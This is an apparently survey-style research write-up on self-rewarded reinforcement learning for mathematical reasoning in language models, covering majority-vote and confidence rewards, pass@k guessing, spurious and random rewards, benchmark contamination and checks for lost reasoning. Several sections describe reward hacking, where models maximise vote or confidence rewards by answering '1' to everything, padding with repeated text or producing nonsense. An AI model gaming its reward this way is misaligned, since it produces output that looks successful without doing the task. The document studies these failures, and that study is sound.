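Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success, and with enough attempts, guessing works well on multiple-choice questions. For a question with four options, random guessing gives

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^k$$

This is 68% for k = 4, 90% for k = 8 and 99% for k = 16. He and colleagues mention this as a weakness of pass@k when comparing models.

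Pass@16 can mislead on multiple-choice benchmarks such as GPQA-Diamond, which has four options per question. Random guessing would score about 99%, while no model in Zhou and colleagues' main results for this benchmark exceeds 92.2%. Qwen3-4B-Base's pass@16 fell from 85.6% before training to 73.5% after TTRL on AIME 2024. This 12-point drop means that the model now spreads its choices over fewer options. It may not reflect any change in how many questions the model can work out, especially as pass@1 rose slightly, from 34.4% to 35.1%.

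A small range of numerical answers causes the same problem. If the answer must be a whole number from 1 to 10, random guessing gives a pass@16 of about 81%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing gives a pass@16 of 1.6%, but a pass@256 of 23%. A model's guesses probably do better, since both models and problem writers produce some numbers more often than others.

Shuffling the model's final answers among the problems and recomputing pass@k gives an estimate of how much lucky guesses contribute to the score. Any success that remains after shuffling can't come from solving the problem. This correction matters most when comparing models before and after training on voted answers, because if a model stops guessing widely, its pass@k will fall even if it can still solve everything it could before.

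### The measures compared

| Measure | Needs correct answers? | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | No | Predictable or repetitive text | A fixed answer after varied text, and failures in which entropy stays high or rises |
| Answer entropy | No | Rollouts for one problem converging on an answer | Whether that answer is right |
| Distinct answers per problem | No | The disappearance of rare answers | Whether those answers were right, and how common each one was |
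| Distinct answers across different problems | No | One answer spreading to unrelated problems | Separate false consensuses with different wrong answers |
| Pass@k, before and after training | Yes | A net loss of correct answers within k attempts | Gains and losses that cancel out, lucky guesses, and whether training with a key would have done the same |
| Pass@k compared with a true-label twin | Yes | A shortfall specific to the self-generated reward | Whether the voting model lost answers or the twin learned new ones, unless the score before training is also known |

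## How can a model stop reasoning while its scores hold up?

The two main kinds of self-generated reward don't measure whether a model's reasoning is sound. A vote compares only final answers, and a confidence reward measures only how predictable the tokens are. If 100 wins the vote on the coat problem, a rollout that reaches 100 by dividing 80 by 0.8 earns the same reward as one that contains nonsense followed by 100.

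Like a vote among the model's own answers, an answer key compares only final answers. But it indirectly encourages reasoning, because a model can rarely get the right answers to thousands of different problems without working them out. Under a vote, the model only has to agree with itself. Shafayat and colleagues point out that it can earn the maximum reward by giving the same response to every question, which may be easier to learn than solving the problems.

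Even the indirect protection is weak on a small training set. After many passes through the 30 AIME questions, a model could in principle have memorized the answer to each question, and scoring against an answer key would reward that too.

### Short responses and padded responses

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems with five different rewards, tuned the settings separately for each, and found that the models failed in different ways.

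One reward was the probability of the whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below 1, so shorter responses tend to score higher. The model became more confident, and its responses became too brief.

Two other rewards were averages over the response's tokens, one of negative entropy and the other of log-probability. Extra tokens raise these averages if they are more predictable than the rest of the response. Repeated text is very predictable, and the models trained on these rewards both began padding their responses with it.

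Three invented responses to one problem show the difference:

| Response | Tokens | Product of probabilities | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer, each token at 0.60 | 5 | 0.078 | −0.511 |
| Full solution, each token at 0.98 | 200 | 0.018 | −0.020 |
| The same solution plus 200 repeated tokens at 0.999 | 400 | 0.014 | −0.011 |

The product is highest for the bare answer and the average is highest for the padded solution.

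He et al. suggest a length correction, such as averaging the log-probabilities, would probably reduce the bias toward short responses. But average log-probability is one of the two rewards that led to repetition in the same comparison, so this correction may just replace short responses with repetitive ones.

Voting and self-certainty declined more slowly, and neither run collapsed within one pass through the data. According to He and colleagues, voting declined more slowly because it ignores individual tokens. They describe self-certainty as less aggressive than rewarding probability directly, because it measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform.

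That explanation seems less well supported. Self-certainty is also an average over tokens, so repetition can raise it, and it has no upper limit, whereas negative entropy can't exceed zero. In Ye and colleagues' longer runs, training on self-certainty ended in confident repetition. The slower decline with self-certainty here may depend on the model and settings.

### Random text and a boxed 1

The most complete loss of reasoning occurred under voting, when Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the DAPO problems. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. Held-out accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about twice the starting model's accuracy and about 75% of what training with an answer key eventually reached.

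By then the model had seen between 6,400 and 9,600 problems, or roughly 37% to 55% of the set. The decline began during the first pass through the data, so repeated training on the same problems can't have caused it.

When accuracy collapsed, the KL divergence from the starting model jumped along with the reward. The reward included a small penalty for this divergence, but the penalty didn't prevent the collapse. After 1,200 steps, the model answered 1 to every prompt. One problem asked how many positive perfect squares below 2,023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight). Before training, the model started to work through the possible squares. Afterward, its whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1.

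Voting doesn't penalize such text, but that doesn't explain why the model drifted into random words rather than writing the answer alone. An entropy reward would have penalized those words, which may be why the entropy-trained models came to produce repetitive text instead.

Shafayat and colleagues saw the same kind of collapse when they trained on 12,000 MATH problems for more than two passes. Qwen3-14B-Base also collapsed on DAPO, so the problem isn't limited to models below 8 billion parameters.

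Shafayat and colleagues' test-time run on AIME 2024 ended differently. For nearly every question, the model came to repeat a single response, but accuracy stayed high, so its answers must still have differed between questions. Besides their conjecture about small training sets, they suggest that training reinforced the line of reasoning behind each winning answer. Accuracy on those 30 questions can't confirm this, because a model that had only memorized its answers would score the same.

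### Fewer second thoughts

Confidence rewards can also make a model check its work less. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability as rewards on several Qwen models, using 7,500 MATH problems. Scores typically rose for about 20 steps and then declined, often to below their starting level.

Much of the early gain came from formatting. Zhang and colleagues sorted Qwen2.5-3B's responses to about 496 MATH-500 problems by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the required format. Only right answers in the right format count toward the score:

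| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

(The paper swaps the totals for right and wrong answers at step 40, and its text repeats the error by giving 235 right answers instead of 261.)

In the first 20 steps, the score rose by 28 problems while the number of right answers fell by two. The model had become better at presenting answers but no better at finding them. The score also depends on finishing within the token limit. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B found the correct value of a product of sines after about 2,900 tokens, started checking it by another method and ran out of tokens. After 40 steps of training on token entropy, it gave a direct solution.

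To measure the change in style, Zhang and colleagues counted 14 "transitional words", including "but", "wait", "suppose", "check" and "alternatively". These words tend to appear where the model could continue in several ways, so they have high entropy, and a reward for confidence discourages them. The next table shows their frequency alongside MATH-500 scores during training on self-certainty:

| Model | Score at steps 0, 20 and 80 (%) | Word frequency at steps 0, 20 and 80 |
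|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7, 62.1, 53.2 | 0.054, 0.044, 0.034 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1, 57.1, 52.2 | 0.053, 0.044, 0.044 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4, 58.3, 45.4 | 0.007, 0.004, 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6, 62.1, 49.6 | 0.005, 0.003, 0.002 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training first corrects underconfidence, such as endless rechecking, and then causes overconfidence, in which the model commits to its first attempt. This is plausible, but the frequency of words like "wait" doesn't track accuracy well. In the first 20 steps, it fell for all four models, while scores rose for two and fell for two. Qwen3-4B then lost another five points with no net change in frequency. A model that stops writing "wait" may have stopped checking its work, or may only have stopped rechecking correct answers.

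### Base and instruction-tuned models

Zhang and colleagues found that confidence rewards improved base models but not instruction-tuned ones. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct got worse on both MATH-500 and GSM8K under all three rewards, which the researchers attribute to its lower starting entropy. To test this, they averaged the parameters of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions. Mixtures with a starting entropy of at least 0.489 improved, while those at 0.436 or below showed little or no gain.

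Mixing the parameters presumably also changes how well a model follows formatting instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of entropy. He et al. also dispute the entropy explanation, based on the model pairs described in the previous section.

The labels are also doubtful, since Zhang and colleagues count Qwen3-1.7B as a base model, but He and colleagues describe the model of that name as the instruction-aligned version of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. A simpler explanation for the early gains would be that a model benefits when many of its correct solutions start out unfinished or badly formatted.

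Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is an exception to the usual decline. Under self-certainty, its MATH-500 score rose from 53.2% to 67.0% by step 80 and was still rising. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's extensive mathematical training lets it reason well with fewer transitional words, but their table of word frequencies doesn't include this model.

### Newer evidence on self-certainty

*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, from October 2026, reports that when Qwen3-1.7B trained on MATH with self-certainty as its reward, its validation accuracy fell from 73.43% at step 30 to zero at step 80. Its average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 over the same period. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero.

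The researchers compared Qwen3-1.7B's best and final checkpoints on a problem that asks for the sum of the proper divisors of 284, then the sum of the proper divisors of that result. The best checkpoint solved it in 2,691 tokens. The final checkpoint used 3,641 tokens and listed the divisors over and over. It calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142, but left 142 out of its list and got 78 instead of 220 for the first sum. Self-certainty was higher for this incorrect response (101.60) than for the correct one (93.74).

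Responses became more repetitive in general. The most frequent word in a response made up 9.07% of it at the best checkpoint and 11.53% at the last.

The accuracy of zero may overstate how much ability the model lost. The researchers raised the length limit to 8,192 tokens for the divisor example, but training allowed only 3,072. If validation used the training limit, some failures may have been unfinished responses. Accuracy with self-certainty ended at 62.7% in another of the paper's comparisons, so it doesn't always fall to zero.

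The paper also constructs a simple model in which the same reward first raises accuracy and then lowers it. The model chooses among three kinds of response, and self-certainty is lowest for a common wrong one, higher for a correct one and highest for a rare wrong one. If their scores are 0, 1 and 2, training passes through stages such as these:

| Stage | Unconfident and wrong | Correct | Very confident and wrong | Average score |
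|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.21 |
| Highest accuracy | 24% | 52% | 24% | 1.00 |
| Later | 2% | 25% | 73% | 1.71 |

Correct responses first become more common as they displace less confident ones, then become rarer as more confident ones displace them. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' account if the less confident responses are solutions that never finish and the more confident ones are hasty mistakes. The construction proves that such a reversal is possible, but not that it caused the collapse in real models.

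### Does the loss come before the score falls?

Very little of this evidence shows a model losing its reasoning while accuracy is still rising. Shafayat et al. document the shift to nonsense in their DAPO run only after accuracy had collapsed. The repetition figures for self-certainty compare the best checkpoint with the last, so they also describe the decline. He et al. tracked length and entropy, which don't show whether the written steps still determine the answer.

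Zhang and colleagues' counts for Qwen2.5-3B come closest to showing this. The score rose from step 0 to step 20 while the number of right answers hardly changed, so there is no clear loss in that period. At step 40, the score was one problem above its starting level even though the model found 30 fewer right answers. Comparing only the scores at steps 0 and 40 would miss that loss, but the full curve shows the score dropping from its peak.

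One of their examples is consistent with this. After 80 steps of training on token entropy, Qwen3-1.7B reduced a polynomial correctly, then added the terms in x wrongly and gave −5x + 3 instead of −13x + 3 without checking the sum. At that point its MATH-500 score was 70.2%, below a peak of 74.8% but well above the initial 58.7%. The response still contains real working, so the example shows that the model skipped a check, not that it stopped reasoning.

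The rewards allow a model to stop reasoning while its score rises, but this remains mostly a possibility because the evidence from these experiments is mainly from after the score peaks.

### Checking the reasoning

Some checks have a record in self-rewarded training, while others are proposals here:

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Response length | Tested |
| Repetition | Tested with a simple word count |
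| Right answers in any format | Tested on one model, needs an answer key |
| Same answer to different questions | Tested |
| Changing a number in the question | Proposal |
| Accuracy with the reasoning cut short | Proposal |
| Reading samples | Used informally |

A change in response length doesn't reliably show whether training is going wrong. Length fell under the probability reward and in several of Zhang and colleagues' collapsed runs, but it also fell in successful TTRL runs. The failed divisor solution was longer than the correct one. Average length can hide very short and very long responses, so it helps to plot the share of responses that contain almost no working and the share that reach the length limit.

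The frequency of the most common word is a crude measure of repetition, because ordinary mathematical writing also repeats words. Counting repeated phrases of, say, ten words would distinguish a loop from normal writing more clearly.

Counting answers across different questions catches a model that always answers 1, but not one that has memorized a separate answer for each question. Changing the numbers in a question can help catch memorization. If a coat costs $120 instead of $80 after a 20% discount, its original price is $150 instead of $100. A model that still answers $100 isn't using the new price. A tester can write many such variants from a template and calculate the answers with a formula.

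A tester can check whether the written steps matter by stopping a response after none, half or all of its reasoning and asking for the answer immediately. Suppose the model is right 20%, 50% and 80% of the time at those points before training, and 78%, 79% and 80% of the time after. Its ordinary score is still 80%, but its answers now barely depend on what it writes. It may have memorized the answers or learned to solve these problems without writing out the steps, so the test should include new problems.

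In another version, the tester changes a number partway through the solution and lets the model continue. If the tester replaces 0.8 with 0.5 in the coat solution and the answer is still 100, either that step didn't determine the answer or the model corrected the error. Reading the continuation should usually show which.

Reading is also the only check in the table that can find an unexpected kind of failure. The sample should be random and include plenty of responses with correct final answers, because the score would miss lost reasoning there. If all the responses in a sample of thirty were sound, that would still be consistent with faulty reasoning in up to about 10% of the rest.

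## What does improvement on other tasks show?

Researchers often test a model on questions it didn't train on, because a model can raise its score on its training questions by memorizing an answer to each one. But scores on new problems can rise without any improvement in the model's mathematics, and they can rise when almost all the training labels are wrong. A higher score on new problems therefore doesn't establish that the model learned something real or that its rewards were mostly right, though researchers tend to infer the first and sometimes both.

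### Transfer between benchmarks

Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with TTRL on one benchmark at a time and tested each resulting model on the other benchmarks with greedy decoding. They report substantial gains throughout and conclude that TTRL doesn't rely on overfitting, because overfitting would have lowered the model's accuracy on other tasks.

Improvement on other tasks counts against pure memorization, but overfitting doesn't have to hurt other tasks. A model could memorize 30 answers and also learn to finish its solutions within the length limit, and a test on other benchmarks would detect only the second change. These benchmarks are also similar to each other, mostly competition mathematics with short final answers, so a habit that helps on one will probably help on the rest.

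A transfer test also measures only one checkpoint, so a gain doesn't rule out a later collapse. In Shafayat and colleagues' long run on the DAPO problems, held-out accuracy roughly doubled before it collapsed.

### Gains from wrong answers

He and colleagues found an improvement that the training labels can hardly explain, in the run described earlier on 32 DAPO problems for which a wrong answer was already common. It is unusual for a wrong answer to be that common, at least on easier problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that on MATH-500, the answers Qwen2.5-3B gives most often are mostly correct, and that moderately frequent answers cause many of the misleading rewards.

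Pseudo-label accuracy on these 32 problems fell to zero, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. So a gain on other problems is not evidence that the pseudo-labels were right.

He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of six MATH-500 problems for 100 epochs, choosing problems on which the highest-scoring rollout was mostly wrong. The reward was average log-probability, without voting. They then checked the greedy answers to two other MATH-500 problems, and both went from wrong to right.

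The two test problems weren't typical, which weakens this second result. They were the two whose answers had changed from wrong to right in the 25 single-problem runs described earlier, where the reward already tended to favor the correct answer. The model was already close to solving them, so almost any training that reinforced its favored responses might have been enough.

### Why wrong training could help

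He and colleagues attribute the improvement to sharpening that spreads from one problem to others. In their account, training on a wrong answer makes the model more likely to give its most probable answer on other problems too, which helps wherever that answer is right.

An invented example shows how easily sharpening can raise average accuracy. Suppose that on every new problem, a model gives its favorite answer with probability 0.5, a runner-up with 0.2 and three other answers with 0.1 each. Sharpening squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the favorite rises to 0.78 and the runner-up falls to about 0.13. If the favorite is correct on half the problems and the runner-up on the other half, average accuracy rises from 35% to 45%. With these starting probabilities, sharpening improves the average as long as the favorite is correct on more than about a fifth of the problems and the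 runner-up is correct on the rest.

This account can be tested by comparing the trained model's accuracy on a new benchmark with the untrained model's voting accuracy there. As with the training problems, sharpening alone can't lift accuracy above that level, so if the trained model scores higher, something else contributed.

Several other changes would also raise the score, even if every pseudo-label were wrong. The model may put more of its answers where the scoring program reads them, finish more of its solutions, or repeat itself less. It may also have seen the benchmark questions during its original training and then become better at recalling the solutions. He and colleagues don't report a run on the same 32 problems with a reward that carries no information, which would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

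### Random, format-only and deliberately wrong rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) reports controls of this kind on a much larger training set, DeepScaleR. Each run trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, and only the reward rule changed between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before this training.

| Reward | A rollout gets 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) |
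|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | Its answer matches the key | 29.1 | 15.3 |
| Majority vote | Its answer matches the untrained model's most frequent answer | 27.1 | – |
| Wrong labels | Its answer matches a majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | A coin toss says so | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format only | It contains a non-empty answer box | 13.8 | 10.3 |

The wrong-label run is a large-scale relative of He and colleagues' 32-problem run. Its training set contained only problems whose majority answer was wrong, and it still produced most of the gain. Voting beat it by 3 points on MATH-500, where each score has a standard error of about 2 points. For this model and this benchmark, then, a gain of 27 points from voting says very little about whether the votes were right. (The voting labels here stayed fixed throughout training, whereas TTRL takes a new vote at each step.)

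Shao and colleagues suggest two reasons why wrong labels might help. Many wrong labels are close to the correct value, so the update reinforces mostly sound reasoning. Also, a rollout can only match a label if the program can extract an answer from it, so wrong labels work partly as a format reward.

### How a coin toss can raise a score

Improvement from training on random rewards is harder to explain. These rewards contain no information about correctness, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so the expected advantage of any given response is zero.

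Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. Once a token's probability has moved more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from its value when the model wrote the rollout, rewards can no longer push it further in that direction, though they can still push it back.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reasoning or Memorization?* why these limits favor tokens that were already likely. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit of 0.68 ever applies. If the token's probability drops below 0.68, GRPO discards updates that would lower it further and keeps those that would raise it. A token with probability 0.5 has limits at 0.4 and 0.6, and both can apply, so GRPO also discards upward updates once the probability passes 0.6.

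When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards no longer reliably improved performance over 650 steps, though individual runs got better or worse by chance.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the likely behaviors is writing Python code, which the model can't run, and predicting the output. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 responses. Those responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%. Problems on which the model switched from plain language to code accounted for 58.3% of the improvement, averaged over the different rewards.

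However, code doesn't explain all of the gains. Shao and colleagues repeated some runs but gave no reward to any response containing the word "python". The format-only reward then stopped helping, but the wrong-label reward gave the same gain on MATH-500 as before.

Most of these effects disappeared outside the Qwen family. OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct labels, and the uninformative rewards had little effect on Llama models or made them worse. Shao and colleagues also ran TTRL on ten models and found that it improved Qwen models but often not the others. This is hard to reconcile with Zuo and colleagues' results, in which Llama-3.1-8B rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Different settings may explain the conflict, since Zuo and colleagues describe failed runs on AIME 2024 with an unsuitable temperature or batch size.

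### Gains without any training

The easiest control is to change the prompt without further training the model. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a note that accompanies Shao and colleagues' paper, reports that adding an irrelevant passage to the prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python added 15.0 points.

Wu and colleagues removed the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's turn and the model's turn begin. With greedy decoding, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 50.6% to 72.2%. Shao and colleagues trained the model with random rewards for 300 steps and reached about 70.8%, slightly below the score from removing the template.

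These figures affect how we should interpret TTRL's results. Zuo and colleagues' greedy baseline for the same model on MATH-500 was also 50.6%, which suggests that they used the template.

| Benchmark | TTRL, before and after (%) | Untrained, no template (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50.6 → 84.2 | 72.2 |
| AMC | 38.6 → 67.5 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 → 43.3 | 13.3 |

Overcoming a badly suited prompt template could account for nearly two thirds of the gain on MATH-500 and half of the gain on AMC, but not for the gain on AIME 2024, where removing the template didn't help. The two papers used different length limits, so the comparison is approximate.

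In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu ask for something similar as a minimum standard for claims that training improved reasoning. The trained model should beat the original model when the original gets a few worked examples in its prompt.

### Questions the model may have seen before

Benchmark problems circulate on the internet with their solutions, and a model may have absorbed them before any reinforcement learning began. This is called contamination. Wu and colleagues tested for it by giving models the first 60% of each problem and checking whether they completed the rest word for word:

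| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen3-8B-Base (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 32.0 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 23.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B could answer some questions without being given their full text. On AIME 2024, with greedy decoding, it got 4 of 30 problems right when given the whole question and also 4 of 30 when given only the first 40%.

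Zuo and colleagues' main results use the mathematics benchmarks MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024, and their transfer test uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model in He and colleagues' wrong-majority run also improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. Wu and colleagues didn't test that model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but larger models from the same family, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all completed problems from both benchmarks. The smaller of these completed fewer MATH-500 problems, so the 1.7-billion-parameter model may have memorized less. Still, its gains on AIME 2024 and AMC could come partly from better recall.

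Newer problems reduce this risk. On AIME 2025, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for correct labels, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. The test has 30 problems, so a gain of 4.5 points is less than one and a half problems.

Wu and colleagues generated a set of random arithmetic problems, RandomCalculation, that no model could have seen. A problem might chain five or ten operations on fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, its score improved steadily and passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and inverted rewards, which favor wrong answers, quickly ruined its performance.

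Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains from uninformative rewards on MATH-500. Their experiment with long arithmetic supports that but doesn't settle it, because the arithmetic problems aren't just newer than competition problems but also different in kind. Their answers are long decimals, and Wu and colleagues had to replace the usual right-or-wrong reward with one for being numerically close. A habit that helps with competition problems, such as setting up the solution as a program, may not help a model that has to do all the arithmetic itself.

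Shao and colleagues also observed behavior that pure memorization doesn't explain well. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered common benchmark questions correctly after they changed the numbers, which it couldn't have done by repeating stored answers. But when they rewrote the same problem as a different story, the model stopped using code. It seems to have learned both particular answers and methods tied to familiar wording.

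### The dispute in 2026

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of their paper, but their February 2026 revision explains it mainly by clipping. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, lists contamination and model strength as rival explanations. Supporters of the model-strength view argue that the bias from clipping is too small to provide a learning signal, and they report gains on models outside the Qwen family. The review notes that the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

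*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues against contamination because its training datasets aren't among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math. But that list may be incomplete, and even if the model had never seen the training problems, it could still recall the test problems.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model can already do. If training with random rewards improves a model, the model could already produce the useful behavior and only needed to do so more reliably. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens, and an OLMo-2 checkpoint responded differently depending on whether the tokens came with ordinary mathematics instructions. Part of a model's gains from training may therefore come from the instructions around the problems. A different checkpoint changed less when trained on identical rollouts and random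 rewards, which suggests that the starting model also matters.

For someone evaluating self-rewarded training, the size of the effect matters more than which of these explanations is right. If a random reward raises the score by 21 points, a voting reward has to raise it by more than 21 before the gain is evidence that voting helps.

### Answer format in other subjects

Better formatting is easiest to mistake for transfer when a model trained on mathematics takes a multiple-choice test in another subject. Lyu (2026) measured this in *Same Answer, New Box* for models trained with answer keys. The extractor, which is the program that reads the answers, often looks first for a letter inside a box because mathematics models present their results that way. An untrained model that writes "The correct answer is B" gets no credit from an extractor that reads only boxes.

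Lyu scored the same stored outputs twice, once with extractors from public code and once with an extractor that also finds answers stated in the text. For four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters, the average gain on three general multiple-choice benchmarks was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the second extractor. About 82% of the apparent transfer therefore came from a change in where the models put their answers. The figure was 77% when language models read a sample of the responses in place of the second extractor.

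The effect depends heavily on the model and the extractor. For a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, only about 2% of the gain came from format, because the untrained model already used the box when asked. On MATH-500 and GSM8K, nearly all readable answers were in boxes both before and after training. Box placement is therefore unlikely to explain a large gain on mathematics benchmarks, though unfinished solutions still could.

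Anyone who has kept the outputs can re-score them without further training. Nobody seems to have done this for models trained on their own votes, but the method does not depend on where the rewards came from.

### Is training on a small test set safe?

He et al. argue that self-generated rewards are safe for test-time training, mainly because small training sets didn't lead to collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with a majority-vote reward on random DAPO subsets of 32, 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 16,384 problems. Each run had 600 steps with 32 problems per step, so the model made 600 passes through the smallest subset and just over one through the largest.

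Only the runs on 32 and 128 problems avoided reward hacking, and the pattern held when the three smallest sizes were repeated with three random seeds. Repetition can't be the main cause of the hacking, since the most repetitive run was among those that avoided it.

The paper proposes that training on a small set of problems causes local overfitting, in which the model's behavior changes on those problems but not much in general. As evidence, it reports that the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057 at the end of the 32-problem run and about twice that at the end of the 512-problem run.

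The reported divergence of 0.057 is probably an average per token, which would add up to about 28 over a 500-token response. The paper's formula defines the divergence over whole responses, but 0.057 is too small for that. If a model goes from giving an answer half the time to giving it every time, that change alone contributes ln 2, or about 0.69. The figure also covers only the training problems, so it doesn't measure how much the model changed elsewhere. Changes confined to those problems wouldn't explain why scores on other benchmarks rose.

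He et al. then trained the same model directly on the 40 problems of AMC 2023. Its accuracy rose and stayed up on those problems and on AIME 2024, while accuracy in a run on the full DAPO set rose and then fell.

Test-time training can be safe for a model's benchmark scores and still fail the user, who wants correct answers to the training questions themselves. The run on 32 wrong majorities kept its benchmark scores up, but by the end its vote was wrong on all 32 training problems.

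Training on equally small sets did cause damage in other studies described earlier. Wang and colleagues' weak model fell to zero on AIME 2025, Lin and colleagues report that performance on individual problems got worse, and Zhou and colleagues found that training on AIME 2024 lowered pass@16 on other benchmarks.

Accuracy after training on a small set of questions also depends on what else is in the set. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) mixed harmful requests into the AMC questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy after TTRL was then between 29.6% and 35.5%, depending on the requests, compared with 37.7% when it trained on AMC questions alone. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's was between 0% and 5.7%, compared with 10.8%.

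He and colleagues' experiments are good evidence that a small set makes general collapse less likely for a model that starts out reasonably capable, but they don't show that the model will keep the right answers it already had.

### Which unseen tasks are informative?

Math problems written after a model's training data was collected are the best test of whether its mathematics improved. AIME 2025 was a fair test for Qwen2.5, but it may well be in the training data of a model trained in 2026. Because a new competition has few problems, it helps to combine several competitions or generate more problems from templates. Given what Shao and colleagues found, changing only the numbers is a weak test, so the generated problems should also change the wording.

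Even on new problems, the score of one trained model isn't enough. The more useful comparison is among copies of the same starting model that differ only in their reward:

| Comparison | What the difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Format-only reward against no training | The value of presenting and finishing answers |
| Random reward against no training | What training brings out without any information about correctness |
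| Voting against random reward | What agreement adds |
| Voting against deliberately wrong labels | What the correct votes add |
| Correct labels against voting | What the wrong votes cost |

The copies should train on the same problems for the same number of steps. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the wrong-label run used only a subset of the problems, so differences between it and the voting run could partly reflect the choice of problems. Repeating all the runs on at least two model families would reduce the risk of mistaking a peculiarity of Qwen for a general result.

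When a model is trained on mathematics, higher scores on science or general-knowledge questions are weak evidence about the pseudo-labels, because the model trained on none of that material and the format of its answers may have changed. A drop in scores that remains after re-scoring is more informative, because it suggests that the training damaged the model's other abilities.

General behavior is the least studied of the three. Benchmarks with short answers don't test whether a model still follows instructions, explains its answers clearly or expresses uncertainty when it should, and a reward for agreement or confidence does nothing to preserve these behaviors. Safety behavior can also improve or worsen, although Khattar and colleagues saw little change when training used only ordinary mathematics problems.

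## Which warning signs can be read without correct answers?

Wang and colleagues conclude from their breakdown of voting error that votes alone generally can't show whether a decisive majority is right. Sampling again can expose a shaky majority, but if a model strongly favors a wrong answer, its votes look as reliable as if it favored the right one. With two possible answers, a model that is right 70% of the time and one that is right 30% of the time produce the same vote splits equally often, so telling which side is right requires a known correct answer.

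### Two problems with the same votes

Suppose a model writes 16 rollouts per step for each of two problems, C and D. On each problem, most rollouts end in one of two answers, labelled X and Y, and the remaining answers all differ from each other. The correct answer is X on problem C and Y on problem D.

| Step | Rollouts ending in X | In Y | In other answers | Vote right on C? | Vote right on D? |
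|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | 5 | Yes | No |
| 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | 4 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 2 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 14 | 2 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |

Majority share, answer entropy and the number of distinct answers are the same for problems C and D at every step. The rewards and advantages are also the same, because the program computes them from the votes alone. An alarm based on these quantities would therefore go off for both problems or for neither.

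Telling C and D apart takes outside information. A person might notice an impossible answer, such as a negative price. Giving the same answer to many unrelated questions is also suspicious. Rephrasing the question or checking the answer with code can also add information, as the next section discusses. Token probabilities might differ between C and D, but they also reflect the model's own preferences. In the earlier divisor example, the wrong solution had higher self-certainty than the right one.

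### Flip rate

Lin and colleagues define the flip rate of problem i at step t as

$$\text{FR}_{i,t} = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t} \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_{i,s} \neq \hat{y}_{i,s-1}\right]$$

where ŷ is the pseudo-label and W is the number of recent votes, which they set to five. In the table above, the label changes twice between steps 1 and 6, so the flip rate at step 6 is 0.4 for both problems. They also use the name for the share of problems whose label changes from one step to the next.

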